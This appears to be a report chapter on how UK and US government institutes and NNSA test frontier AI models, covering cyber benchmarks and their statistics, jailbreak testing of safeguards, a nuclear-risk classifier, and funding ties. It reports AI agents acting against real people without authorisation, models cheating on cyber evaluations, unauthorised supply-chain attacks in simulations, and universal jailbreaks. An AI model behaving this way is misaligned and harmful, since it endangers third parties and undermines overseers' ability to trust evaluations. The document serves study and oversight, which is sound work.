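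AISI also studied what a model could do with human help. When the upgraded Sonnet failed a cyber task, staff gave it hints or corrected its course to see how much help it needed. On one hard task, which an automatic score would have recorded only as a failure, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, even with more hints.

The testers limited each attempt on Cybench to 100 messages and gave each model ten attempts per task. Sonnet's success rate was less than one percentage point lower when CAISI counted only the tasks solved within 50 messages, which suggested that a higher limit would add little. But o1 kept solving tasks after the other models had levelled off. The institutes also spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person, and they said this might lead them to understate what the models could do.

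By 2026 that caution looked justified. Work by AISI and the security company Irregular supported the earlier warning about low-budget tests, and AISI later found that raising the usual limits also changed how fast models appeared to improve. A limit that hardly mattered for Sonnet in 2024 could therefore hide much of what a newer model can do.

### What the 2024 tests found

The institutes mainly used other models as baselines. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with the previous Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, although not every test included all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to this list. The biology test also had a human baseline from experts with PhD-level training.

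For cyber tasks, the institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it failed. For software, machine learning and reasoning tasks, AISI reported the average success rate for single attempts. The MLAgentBench score runs from 0% for the system before any improvement to 100% for the best human result.

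| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, non-expert level (AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice level (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (AISI) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
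| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 report gives two different scores for the apprentice-level cyber tasks. The summary gives 46%, which would put o1 level with Sonnet, and the detailed results give 36%, which would put it behind. The detailed section says there were 13 such tasks. Six successes out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number of successes out of 13 comes to 36%. One of the figures is evidently a mistake, but it is unclear from the report which one.

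On LAB-Bench, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. It was about as good at reading tables, and clearly worse at planning cloning experiments, understanding laboratory protocols and reading figures. o1 matched the experts only on tables, though it also matched them on cloning when CAISI let it answer each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

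CAISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. It rewrote questions from five parts of the sequence test so that the models had to produce the answers themselves. Scores for o1 and most of the other models generally fell, but some of o1's wrong answers were off by only one. A biologist who could check its work might still find such a model useful, so the question format affects how capable the model appears.

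The results were clearer in the safeguard tests on Sonnet, where both institutes found that known jailbreaks, with little or no change, could get the model to comply with many harmful requests. AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that other public systems had the same weakness.

CAISI scored the answers with a non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests, so it depended on Anthropic for the judge as well as the model under test. CAISI staff checked the judge against 50 answers they had graded by hand on a five-point scale. The judge's scores matched theirs exactly for 32 answers and were within one point for 47. That is close enough to show that a jailbreak works, but not to distinguish between jailbreaks with similar scores.

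The institutes said in both reports that nobody should take the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. They had tested a few subjects, for a limited time, on a version that might differ from the one customers would get. They also warned that their comparisons could not reliably rank the models.

### How much a gap of four tasks means

The largest lead for o1 in the cyber tests was on Cybench, where it solved 18 of 40 tasks (45%) and the best comparison models solved 14 (35%). It might not have led on a different set of 40 similar tasks.

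The institutes reported a standard error for each score, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. They calculated it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)) for a score *p* on *n* tasks, which gives 8.0 percentage points for o1 and 7.6 for the best comparison models. If the two models had faced separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points. A ten-point gap would then be smaller than its standard error, and very weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

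But the models faced the same 40 tasks, and o1 solved every task that any of the others solved. Against each of the two models that scored 35%, o1 did better on four tasks and the same on 36. The standard error of that paired difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/39), or 4.8 points, so o1's 10-point lead is about twice its standard error.

That makes the result more impressive, but four tasks are too few for the usual rule of thumb to be reliable. If two models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any task on which they differed. One particular model would then win all four by luck one time in 16, and one or the other would do so one time in eight. The result is decent but not conclusive evidence that o1 was better at this kind of challenge. All three tasks that only o1 solved were in cryptography, so its lead may not extend to hacking in general.

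Chance also affects whether a model solves a given task. o1 solved one of those three cryptography tasks in only one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, it would fail all of another ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and in that case its lead would shrink to three tasks. The upgraded Sonnet's score rose by one task between the two reports, from 32.5% to 35%.

Most of the other gaps in the cyber results are no more certain. In the first test, Sonnet led on AISI's apprentice-level tasks by 36% to 29%, a difference of one task out of 14. The standard errors also do not cover the effect of changing the agent or the budget. Sonnet's score on MLAgentBench fell from 57% to 49% between the two reports, after CAISI changed the limits on messages and time. Some of that fall may be chance, but it is as large as many of the differences between models.

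### The safeguard tests of 2025

The 2024 tests mainly measured the models, and developers handled the fixes. When NIST announced the first agreements, it said the American institute also planned to suggest safety improvements. In 2025, testing and fixing became parts of the same process.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protected models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them prototypes before release, along with models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also shared the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the scores the classifiers produced during testing. At critical times, Anthropic and the institutes were in touch every day.

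The testers found weaknesses before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses one by one. In one case it decided that the safeguard's design was at fault and restructured it, which a pass-or-fail test might not have led it to do.

OpenAI worked with the two institutes on different problems. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI found. They appeared harmless at first, but CAISI showed that an attacker could take over the computer the agent was using by combining them with a way of misleading the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

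AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. It received unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI built special configurations in response to AISI's findings, and the teams then repeated the cycle of attack and repair. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to enforcement and further training of its classifiers.

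The sharing clearly helped, because an outsider would have had to guess how the safeguards worked. OpenAI also exempted AISI from the account bans it would have imposed on anyone else who kept attacking them. OpenAI reports that by the end, AISI thought the complete system was substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably catch a real attacker during the attempt.

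But the developers also set the standard for these tests. AISI looked for biological misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it, and Anthropic gave the testers its list of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging answers. A tester working to that standard can show that a filter lets through something the company wanted to block, but is less likely to find that the company should have blocked more. However, Anthropic says the institutes also questioned its assumptions about threats and the evidence it needed, so they were not confined to its list.

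Nearly all the detail about this work comes from the companies. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short statement, AISI thanks them for their non-public tools and information and refers readers to their posts. NIST (2025) does the same. None of these accounts gives the number of failed attacks, the time each success took or the weaknesses that remained. Without those details, a dozen vulnerability reports could mean that the safeguards were poor or that the testers were very good and had a great deal of help.

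Even after the repairs, AISI announced in February 2026 an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its testers have since moved on to testing the monitors that companies use internally to watch their own AI systems. They could hardly test these monitors without the companies' help.

### Harder tests and riskier conditions in 2026

AISI has had to keep replacing its cyber tests. In late 2024 most of its tasks were at the non-expert or apprentice level. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders or security monitoring.

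A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The first improvement could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which one a result describes.

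AISI's estimates of progress have changed as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). When models can complete every simulation, the test can no longer show which is stronger, and AISI needs a harder one.

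An AISI test comparing an old simulation with a new one went wrong in the summer of 2026. AISI ran seven models through the two simulations, 122 times in all. It gave the agents access to the open internet, as a capable human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it said it could do as a trusted testing partner. AISI chose to combine these conditions, which the developers had made possible.

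Some agents then took prolonged action against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. This was the test, mentioned earlier, in which Mythos 5 used fake identities. A test with no internet access and full safeguards would have avoided the incident but would have shown less about what the models could do. In October AISI described how it had changed the security of its tests and acknowledged that more work remained.

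Developers run their own tests as well as the institutes' and decide how to combine them in the system card. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic includes external testing in the autonomy section, alongside its own task-based tests and the results of an internal survey. The institutes can also design tests together. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

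### Inspect and other shared tools

AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, to the public in 2024. Inspect supplies the parts most tests need, such as ways to prompt a model, give it tools, hold a long exchange with it and have another model grade the answers. AISI presented the release as a way to help governments, companies and researchers coordinate.

CAISI used Inspect for its Cybench and MLAgentBench tests in both joint evaluations of 2024. Shared software makes it easier for one institute to rerun another's test and find out why the scores differ. AISI has since added tools for isolating agents from other computers and for reading the agents' logs. It has also added optstop, which continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. This could save money, because newer models require large testing budgets.

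Logs have become more important because models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Its newer tool, Transect, helps people follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the log.

Sharing Inspect does not reveal the test questions, but AISI has also published dozens of complete evaluations. Researchers and developers can use these to check their models, but developers can also train on them. A fault in shared software could also distort several institutes' results at once and make them appear to confirm each other.

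### Hidden tasks and shared blind spots

A held-out test, whose questions the developer has not seen, guards against training towards the test, which can happen by accident. Answers to public challenges circulate online, and a company may pick them up when it collects vast amounts of text for training.

In 2024, AISI compared Sonnet's results on public and private cyber tasks to look for signs that the model had memorised answers. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, which would be consistent with having seen some of the public answers. But there were few tasks, the two sets differed in content, and the people who rated their difficulty knew which tasks were public. AISI concluded that memorised answers probably did not explain its main findings. CAISI had no such check on Cybench, where every task was public.

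Keeping a task hidden is hard once testing begins. A closed model normally runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so testers must send their questions there. Neither 2024 report sets out rules on whether a company may keep those questions or train on them. Discussing the results also reveals something about the test, and the institutes named and briefly described several private tasks in the reports. An institute that wants to compare models over several years therefore has to keep some tasks in reserve or write new ones.

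Models may also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a closed test environment. Despite the precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, even if its developer has never seen the questions.

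The case for sharing information is strong when testing safeguards, because the aim is to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible. When an institute measures a model's abilities, the developer can explain how to run the model well without seeing the tasks. An institute could work openly with the developer on a model's safeguards, then have a separate team attack the finished product with methods the developer has not seen. The accounts of the 2025 work do not mention such a final test.

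Hidden questions do not help if everyone overlooks the same risk. The former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff at the AI Security Institute know how these models work but may share their old colleagues' assumptions about what could go wrong. Specialists from elsewhere in government can correct some of those shared assumptions. In the o1 test, experts from the NSA and CISA read the logs and commented on how realistic the tasks were and how the model might perform in real operations.

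The 2026 incident shows that a risk can appear outside the test meant for it. AISI had already been studying whether models would sabotage safety research, so it knew that they might act against their instructions. But a routine measurement of hacking skill led agents to act against real people. In September AISI published a new evaluation that looked for similar behaviour in simulations. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

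## The nuclear case: how NNSA and Anthropic divided the work

A developer that saw the questions in a cyber test could mark the answers itself, but not those in a full test on nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed is secret by law. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knew what a dangerous answer looked like, and Anthropic had the model and its users' conversations, but neither could share everything it held.

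### Why the company could not mark its own test

A hacking test can largely be scored automatically by checking whether the model finds the hidden flag. Evaluators can't check a model's advice about nuclear weapons by following it, so someone who already knows the right answer has to read the model's response.

If an engineer with no security clearance asks Claude about a problem in nuclear weapon design and gets a confident, detailed reply, the engineer can't tell whether it is right. If the reply is correct, the saved conversation on a commercial company's computers may itself be a nuclear secret under the Atomic Energy Act. An NNSA official couldn't confirm the answer without giving the secret away.

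Secrecy also limits where the work can happen. The law calls this kind of information Restricted Data, and it must be handled on separate computer systems. In June NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud environment with Amazon Web Services for data at the "Secret/Restricted Data" level.

### Red-teaming in a top secret environment

In April 2024 NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses, to learn whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first reported the tests that November. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company had prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

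The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and by November it had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". NNSA had already been running AI safety tests in classified settings for six months when President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to do so in October.

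NNSA had more control at this stage than the civilian institutes had in their tests. Its staff attacked the model, and only people with their knowledge could judge whether an answer was dangerous. Anthropic still decided whether to supply a model.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, so the public does not know whether Claude's answers to NNSA included anything that would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The company said it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

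### From a list of indicators to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a defence, and Anthropic described the result in August 2025. NNSA used what it had learned from its attacks on Claude to draw up a list of indicators to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team.

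Choosing the list of indicators was probably the most important decision in the project, and the government made it. The list determined what the classifier would look for, and NNSA would have had to leave out anything too secret to describe. The classifier could therefore be weakest on the subjects that worry the agency most, unless broad indicators covered the secret details without revealing them. For example, a rule to flag every question about a certain component does not disclose how the component works.

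The list is not public, which makes sense because publishing it would show people what to avoid saying. But without it, outsiders cannot judge whether NNSA drew the line in the right place.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could pick out concerning conversations in real time. The company tested it with synthetic prompts, made-up examples of what a user might type, so that it wouldn't have to show NNSA its users' conversations or see the agency's secrets. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

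Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the prompts' intended labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the two repeated the process.

At this stage, NNSA could object to a label, but Anthropic generated the prompts and so largely determined how varied and difficult they were. Someone who wanted to hide their purpose might spread innocent-looking questions over several weeks. The test would include a case like that only if NNSA had given one as an example or Anthropic had thought of it.

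NNSA could have made the final check stricter by keeping some prompts secret, running the finished classifier on them in its own secure environment and giving Anthropic only the score. Anthropic describes no such step. It describes repeated rounds of testing and revision, which tend to inflate a classifier's results if the same prompts are reused. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the company used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing, while Anthropic mentions using them only for testing. If the final test included training prompts, its results would overstate the classifier's performance.

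### How much the test figures can show

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios first reported that the tool had labelled benign conversations as harmful, then corrected the story to say that it had missed 5.2% of the harmful ones.

The three figures together reveal the make-up of the test. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, 3.8% of all the prompts must be the same thing as 5.2% of the concerning ones. Concerning prompts therefore made up 3.8/5.2, or about 73%, of the total. Anthropic did not publish the counts, but a test of 316 prompts would fit all the figures, with 219 of 231 concerning prompts caught and no false alarms among 85 benign ones. (This assumes that all of the "more than 300" prompts were in the final test.)

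Those counts establish the detection rate fairly well. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 91% to 97%. The classifier might miss anywhere from one in 33 to one in 11 concerning prompts, but it clearly catches most prompts of this kind.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain because so few of the prompts were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5% of benign prompts would still make no mistakes on 85 of them about one time in 20 (0.965⁸⁵ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore rules out a rate much above 3.5%, but it does not show that the rate is close to zero.

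That uncertainty matters because concerning conversations are rare in real use. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations in general rare, but gives no figure. If, to take an invented example, one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of benign conversations it flagged would depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

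| Assumed false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 85 benign prompts | Benign conversations flagged per million | Benign conversations flagged for each concerning one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 | 11 |
| 1% | 43% | 10,000 | 105 |
| 3.5% | 5% | 35,000 | 369 |

A classifier with any of the first three rates could easily have produced Anthropic's result. But about half of its flags would be correct at a rate of 0.01%, compared with fewer than one in 100 at 1%.

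The bottom row is surely too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole. Most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics, so they are easier to clear than the test's benign prompts, which were presumably about nuclear physics. If Anthropic ran the classifier only on conversations about nuclear subjects, a larger share of them would be concerning. If one in 1,000 were, the numbers in the last column would fall to about a tenth of those shown.

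To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts and no false alarms. Collecting these prompts would not have been very hard, because software can generate them and people without a security clearance can recognise that most questions about radiotherapy or electricity prices are harmless.

The headline figure of 96% is a poor guide to performance in real use, because it depends on the mix of prompts. In the invented example above, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

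These calculations also treat each prompt as an independent trial. Anthropic generated its prompts from a set of NNSA examples, so some may have been close variants of one another. If so, the 316 prompts would contain less information than 316 independent ones. A confidence interval also doesn't account for the risk that real users write differently from the people or software that wrote the test prompts.

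### The classifier on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on what it calls "a percentage" of Claude conversations. It does not give the figure, and it describes the classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards.

Anthropic made nearly every decision from this point on. A classifier of this kind gives each conversation a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Anthropic presumably sets the threshold, since it runs the system, and its account describes no role for NNSA in that choice or in deciding what happens to a flagged conversation.

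Real conversations were messier than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then ran them through a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed they were harmless.

The episode gives sceptics some support, because the false-alarm rate was not zero and false alarms can arrive in clusters when the news changes, which a test with a fixed set of prompts would not reveal. It also gives optimists some support, because flags were checked further. If a second tool can clear most false alarms with little effort, ten of them for every real case may be tolerable.

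How tolerable false alarms are depends on what happens to the user when a conversation is flagged. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations. Anthropic's account describes a tool for monitoring and flagging, and does not mention blocking. If the classifier blocked conversations, a false alarm could stop a student from finishing an assignment. A silent monitor would let the student continue, although the company would examine the conversation more closely. Silent monitoring would also reveal less to an attacker, who could otherwise try different wordings, see which ones went through, and work out part of NNSA's list.

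Anthropic says the classifier flagged prompts from the company's own red team, whose members did not know it was running, and offers this as evidence that it catches real threats. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration. But the red team was deliberately writing concerning prompts, much like the ones in the test, and a person with something to hide would be more careful.

Anthropic also says that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it does not say how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many concerning ones it missed. The number missed would be very hard to find. At the hypothetical rate of one concerning conversation in 10,000, staff would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find one, and the classifier would already have caught most of the concerning ones they found.

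Anthropic itself decided that the conversations about the Middle East were harmless. NNSA's specialists would have been the best judges of the borderline cases, but they may never have seen them because Anthropic was protecting its users' privacy.

### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, told Wired that Anthropic's promise was "both a magic trick and security theater". The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI* excerpts the article, in which she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal any and the classifier is pointless.

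The premise is plausible, at least for the models of 2024. A company that trains on public text should not have weapon designs in its data, unless someone has leaked them or published them by mistake. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone. A model might help by gathering and explaining public facts that would take a person months to find, or by doing calculations from published physics, and neither requires secret training data. The classifier is also meant to detect people who seem to be working on a weapon, which could be useful even if Claude's answers were worthless to them.

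NNSA's red-teaming could show how much of Khlaaf's objection applies. She was probably right about those models if NNSA's experts spent a year attacking Claude and got nothing useful, and wrong if they got something. But the findings are secret, so the public has to take the need for the classifier on trust, which is a large part of why it looks like theatre to sceptics.

In August 2025, Anthropic justified the classifier mainly by pointing to future models. It wrote that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether those models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. This partly addresses Khlaaf's objection, since it does not depend on Claude having been dangerous already. It makes sense to build and test a filter before a model needs one. But the same reasoning supports continued testing, because a list based on attacks on the models of 2024 and 2025 may not cover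 what people ask of later models.

Khlaaf's other objection is that private companies gain access to sensitive nuclear information. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) make the general argument in *Fission for Algorithms*, saying that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. A model trained on such information would carry traces of it that attackers might be able to extract, and the companies would hold the data on their own cloud systems. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons also rely on much of the same knowledge, so data that looks civilian can still help someone build a bomb. Their main examples are proposals to use AI in licensing nuclear power stations, along with OpenAI's partnership with the US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security.

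The classifier is a milder case than these. NNSA decided what to share, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company trained Claude on nuclear secrets. Anthropic says synthetic data made it possible to test the classifier while NNSA kept its information classified and the company protected its users' data. Some risk remains because a list of what worries the government is itself sensitive. Anthropic doesn't specify the list's classification level, so it may have gone only to employees with clearances.

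The concern applies more strongly to Anthropic's other work with the Energy Department. Anthropic has rolled out Claude at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, and has proposed using it to draw on fifty years of the department's research. Those plans could give a commercial model access to far more government knowledge than the list of indicators did, though much of that research is presumably not secret.

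Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that attackers can get around any protection built into a generative model. AISI's success in finding universal jailbreaks, described earlier, gives that claim some support. Adding a separate classifier makes a system harder to attack than refusals alone do, since the attacker has to get past both, but it would be unwise to treat it as a guarantee.

### The plan to share the method

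Anthropic said in its announcement that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic hoped the project would serve as a blueprint for any developer that wanted to build something similar with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

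That may be too optimistic, because another developer could copy the method of generating and checking synthetic prompts but would also need the indicators, which belong to NNSA. Anthropic's phrase "in partnership with NNSA" suggests that each company would have to deal directly with the agency, which would let the government decide who got help. The announcement set no date for the sharing and left other companies free to ignore it. A later statement by Anthropic lists the classifier among its "past projects" with the Energy Department and mentions no other developer using it.

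There is a good safety reason to share, because someone blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model. But if every company used the same list, their filters would all have the same gaps.

### The dispute of 2026

That later statement announced a multi-year partnership between Anthropic and the Energy Department, so relations were good at the time. They broke down in February 2026 over the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the argument reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

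On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). He gave them six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which could stop military contractors from working with it. The Pentagon confirmed the designation on 5 March, a move that Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) called unprecedented.

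The order reached NNSA through the Energy Department. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The national laboratories, which had helped build the classifier, faced a further complication because contractors run them. In *Can your lab still use Claude?*, Buntz (2026) reported in March that defence contractors and federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work.

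The order did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier, which runs on the company's systems and monitors its customers. But NNSA staff can't red-team Claude without using Claude. If they had to stop, Anthropic could keep running the classifier with the old list, but it would lose the people who could identify what the list was missing. The dispute could have ended the nuclear work even though it had nothing to do with the quality of that work.

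It is not clear that this happened. The government did not cut all its ties with Anthropic after February. In May CAISI's agreement with the company was still in force, and Anthropic said that the US government had helped to test Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, were also using Mythos 5 until they lost access that month. Agencies evidently made exceptions or were slow to act.

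Relations improved in one respect that summer. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department was lifting the controls described earlier. But the Pentagon was still speeding up its move to other companies' models in September, after the six months had run out, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

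NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's plans do not determine what it will do. The spokesperson's statement in March appears to be the latest public comment on NNSA's work with Anthropic, and it does not make clear whether anyone at the agency is still testing Claude or updating the list.

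## Funding: evaluations that developers pay for or help design

Governments fund AISI and CAISI, and there is no public evidence that either charges developers for tests. But developers contribute money, computing credits and staff to programmes the institutes run or sponsor, and they pay private evaluators directly.

### What each kind of support could buy

Suppose the fictional test of a company network described earlier costs £200,000 to build and run. If the developer pays a private tester that amount as a fee, the tester has a reason to keep the developer happy, because the developer can take next year's contract elsewhere. The contract may also determine who owns the tasks and whether the tester can publish.

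The developer could instead give the £200,000 as a grant to a fund that supports many projects. It would then have little say over any single result, but it might influence which subjects the fund supports. For example, the fund could pay for good work on hacking and nothing on a subject that embarrasses its donors, and no single grant would look biased.

Free access to models or computers usually costs a developer less than the list price, so a large gift can be fairly cheap for the developer. The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to the AI Biosecurity Lab could be worth more than the Treasury's new money for AISI. Researchers with free credits for one company's models will tend to study those models. A small allowance of credits can also make a model look weaker than it is, as AISI found in its work on compute budgets.

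Prize money is harder for a sponsor to misuse because it goes to people who break the model, a result the sponsor may not like. The sponsor can still influence which models and scenarios the contest includes and who receives the winning attacks.

Staff time is the hardest contribution to price. In 2025, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic spent months helping the institutes attack the companies' safeguards, and the value of that help doesn't appear in any budget. The work gave the companies early knowledge of the tests and a say in how they worked.

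### AISI's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, began in July 2025 with £15 million to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its donors include companies whose models AISI tests, though most of the research does not evaluate any particular model. Anthropic was one of the first backers, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services would provide computing resources.

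OpenAI, Microsoft and several other funders joined the fund later. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, this brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. About a fifth of the fund therefore came from a company whose models AISI tests. The money goes to outside researchers, so if OpenAI stopped giving, AISI would have a smaller programme to run but would not have to dismiss any testers.

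The first round received more than 800 applications. AISI staff called Research Sponsors reviewed the outlines, and the project shortlisted 101. The sponsors then helped applicants improve their proposals, and a separate panel assessed them, so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. A selection board chose the final 60 projects.

OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence this process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. That is believable for the first round, because AISI had a pool of reviewed proposals by the time OpenAI announced its grant. However, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions, and does not specify how much those scores count.

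The rules on publication are also loose. Applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) replies that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source. Projects with venture capital might face extra restrictions to protect commercial information. Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on, in principle even to a company that contributed funding.

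The field is small enough that some people hold several roles. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, is one of the expert advisers who guide the project's research focus. He is also a member of OpenAI's board, according to Transformer, and a senior author at Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competitions described below. An adviser with ties to a donor should probably stay out of decisions about that donor's interests, though none of this shows that Kolter favoured anyone.

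UK AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026. Its web page *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

### The red-teaming competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents and make them break their own rules. Gray Swan (2025) names AISI as the main sponsor and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers as additional funders. Together the sponsors offered $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan did not publish how much each gave.

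*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Gray Swan and AISI staff wrote together, describes 44 scenarios that the team built by hand. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, including many against every model. Software judged each attack first. AISI helped calibrate that software and ruled on appeals, and CAISI joined as a co-judge.

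Among the sponsors' models, Anthropic's took four of the top five places for resisting attacks, but OpenAI's ranged from fourth to nineteenth. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not have deliberately favored a sponsor's.

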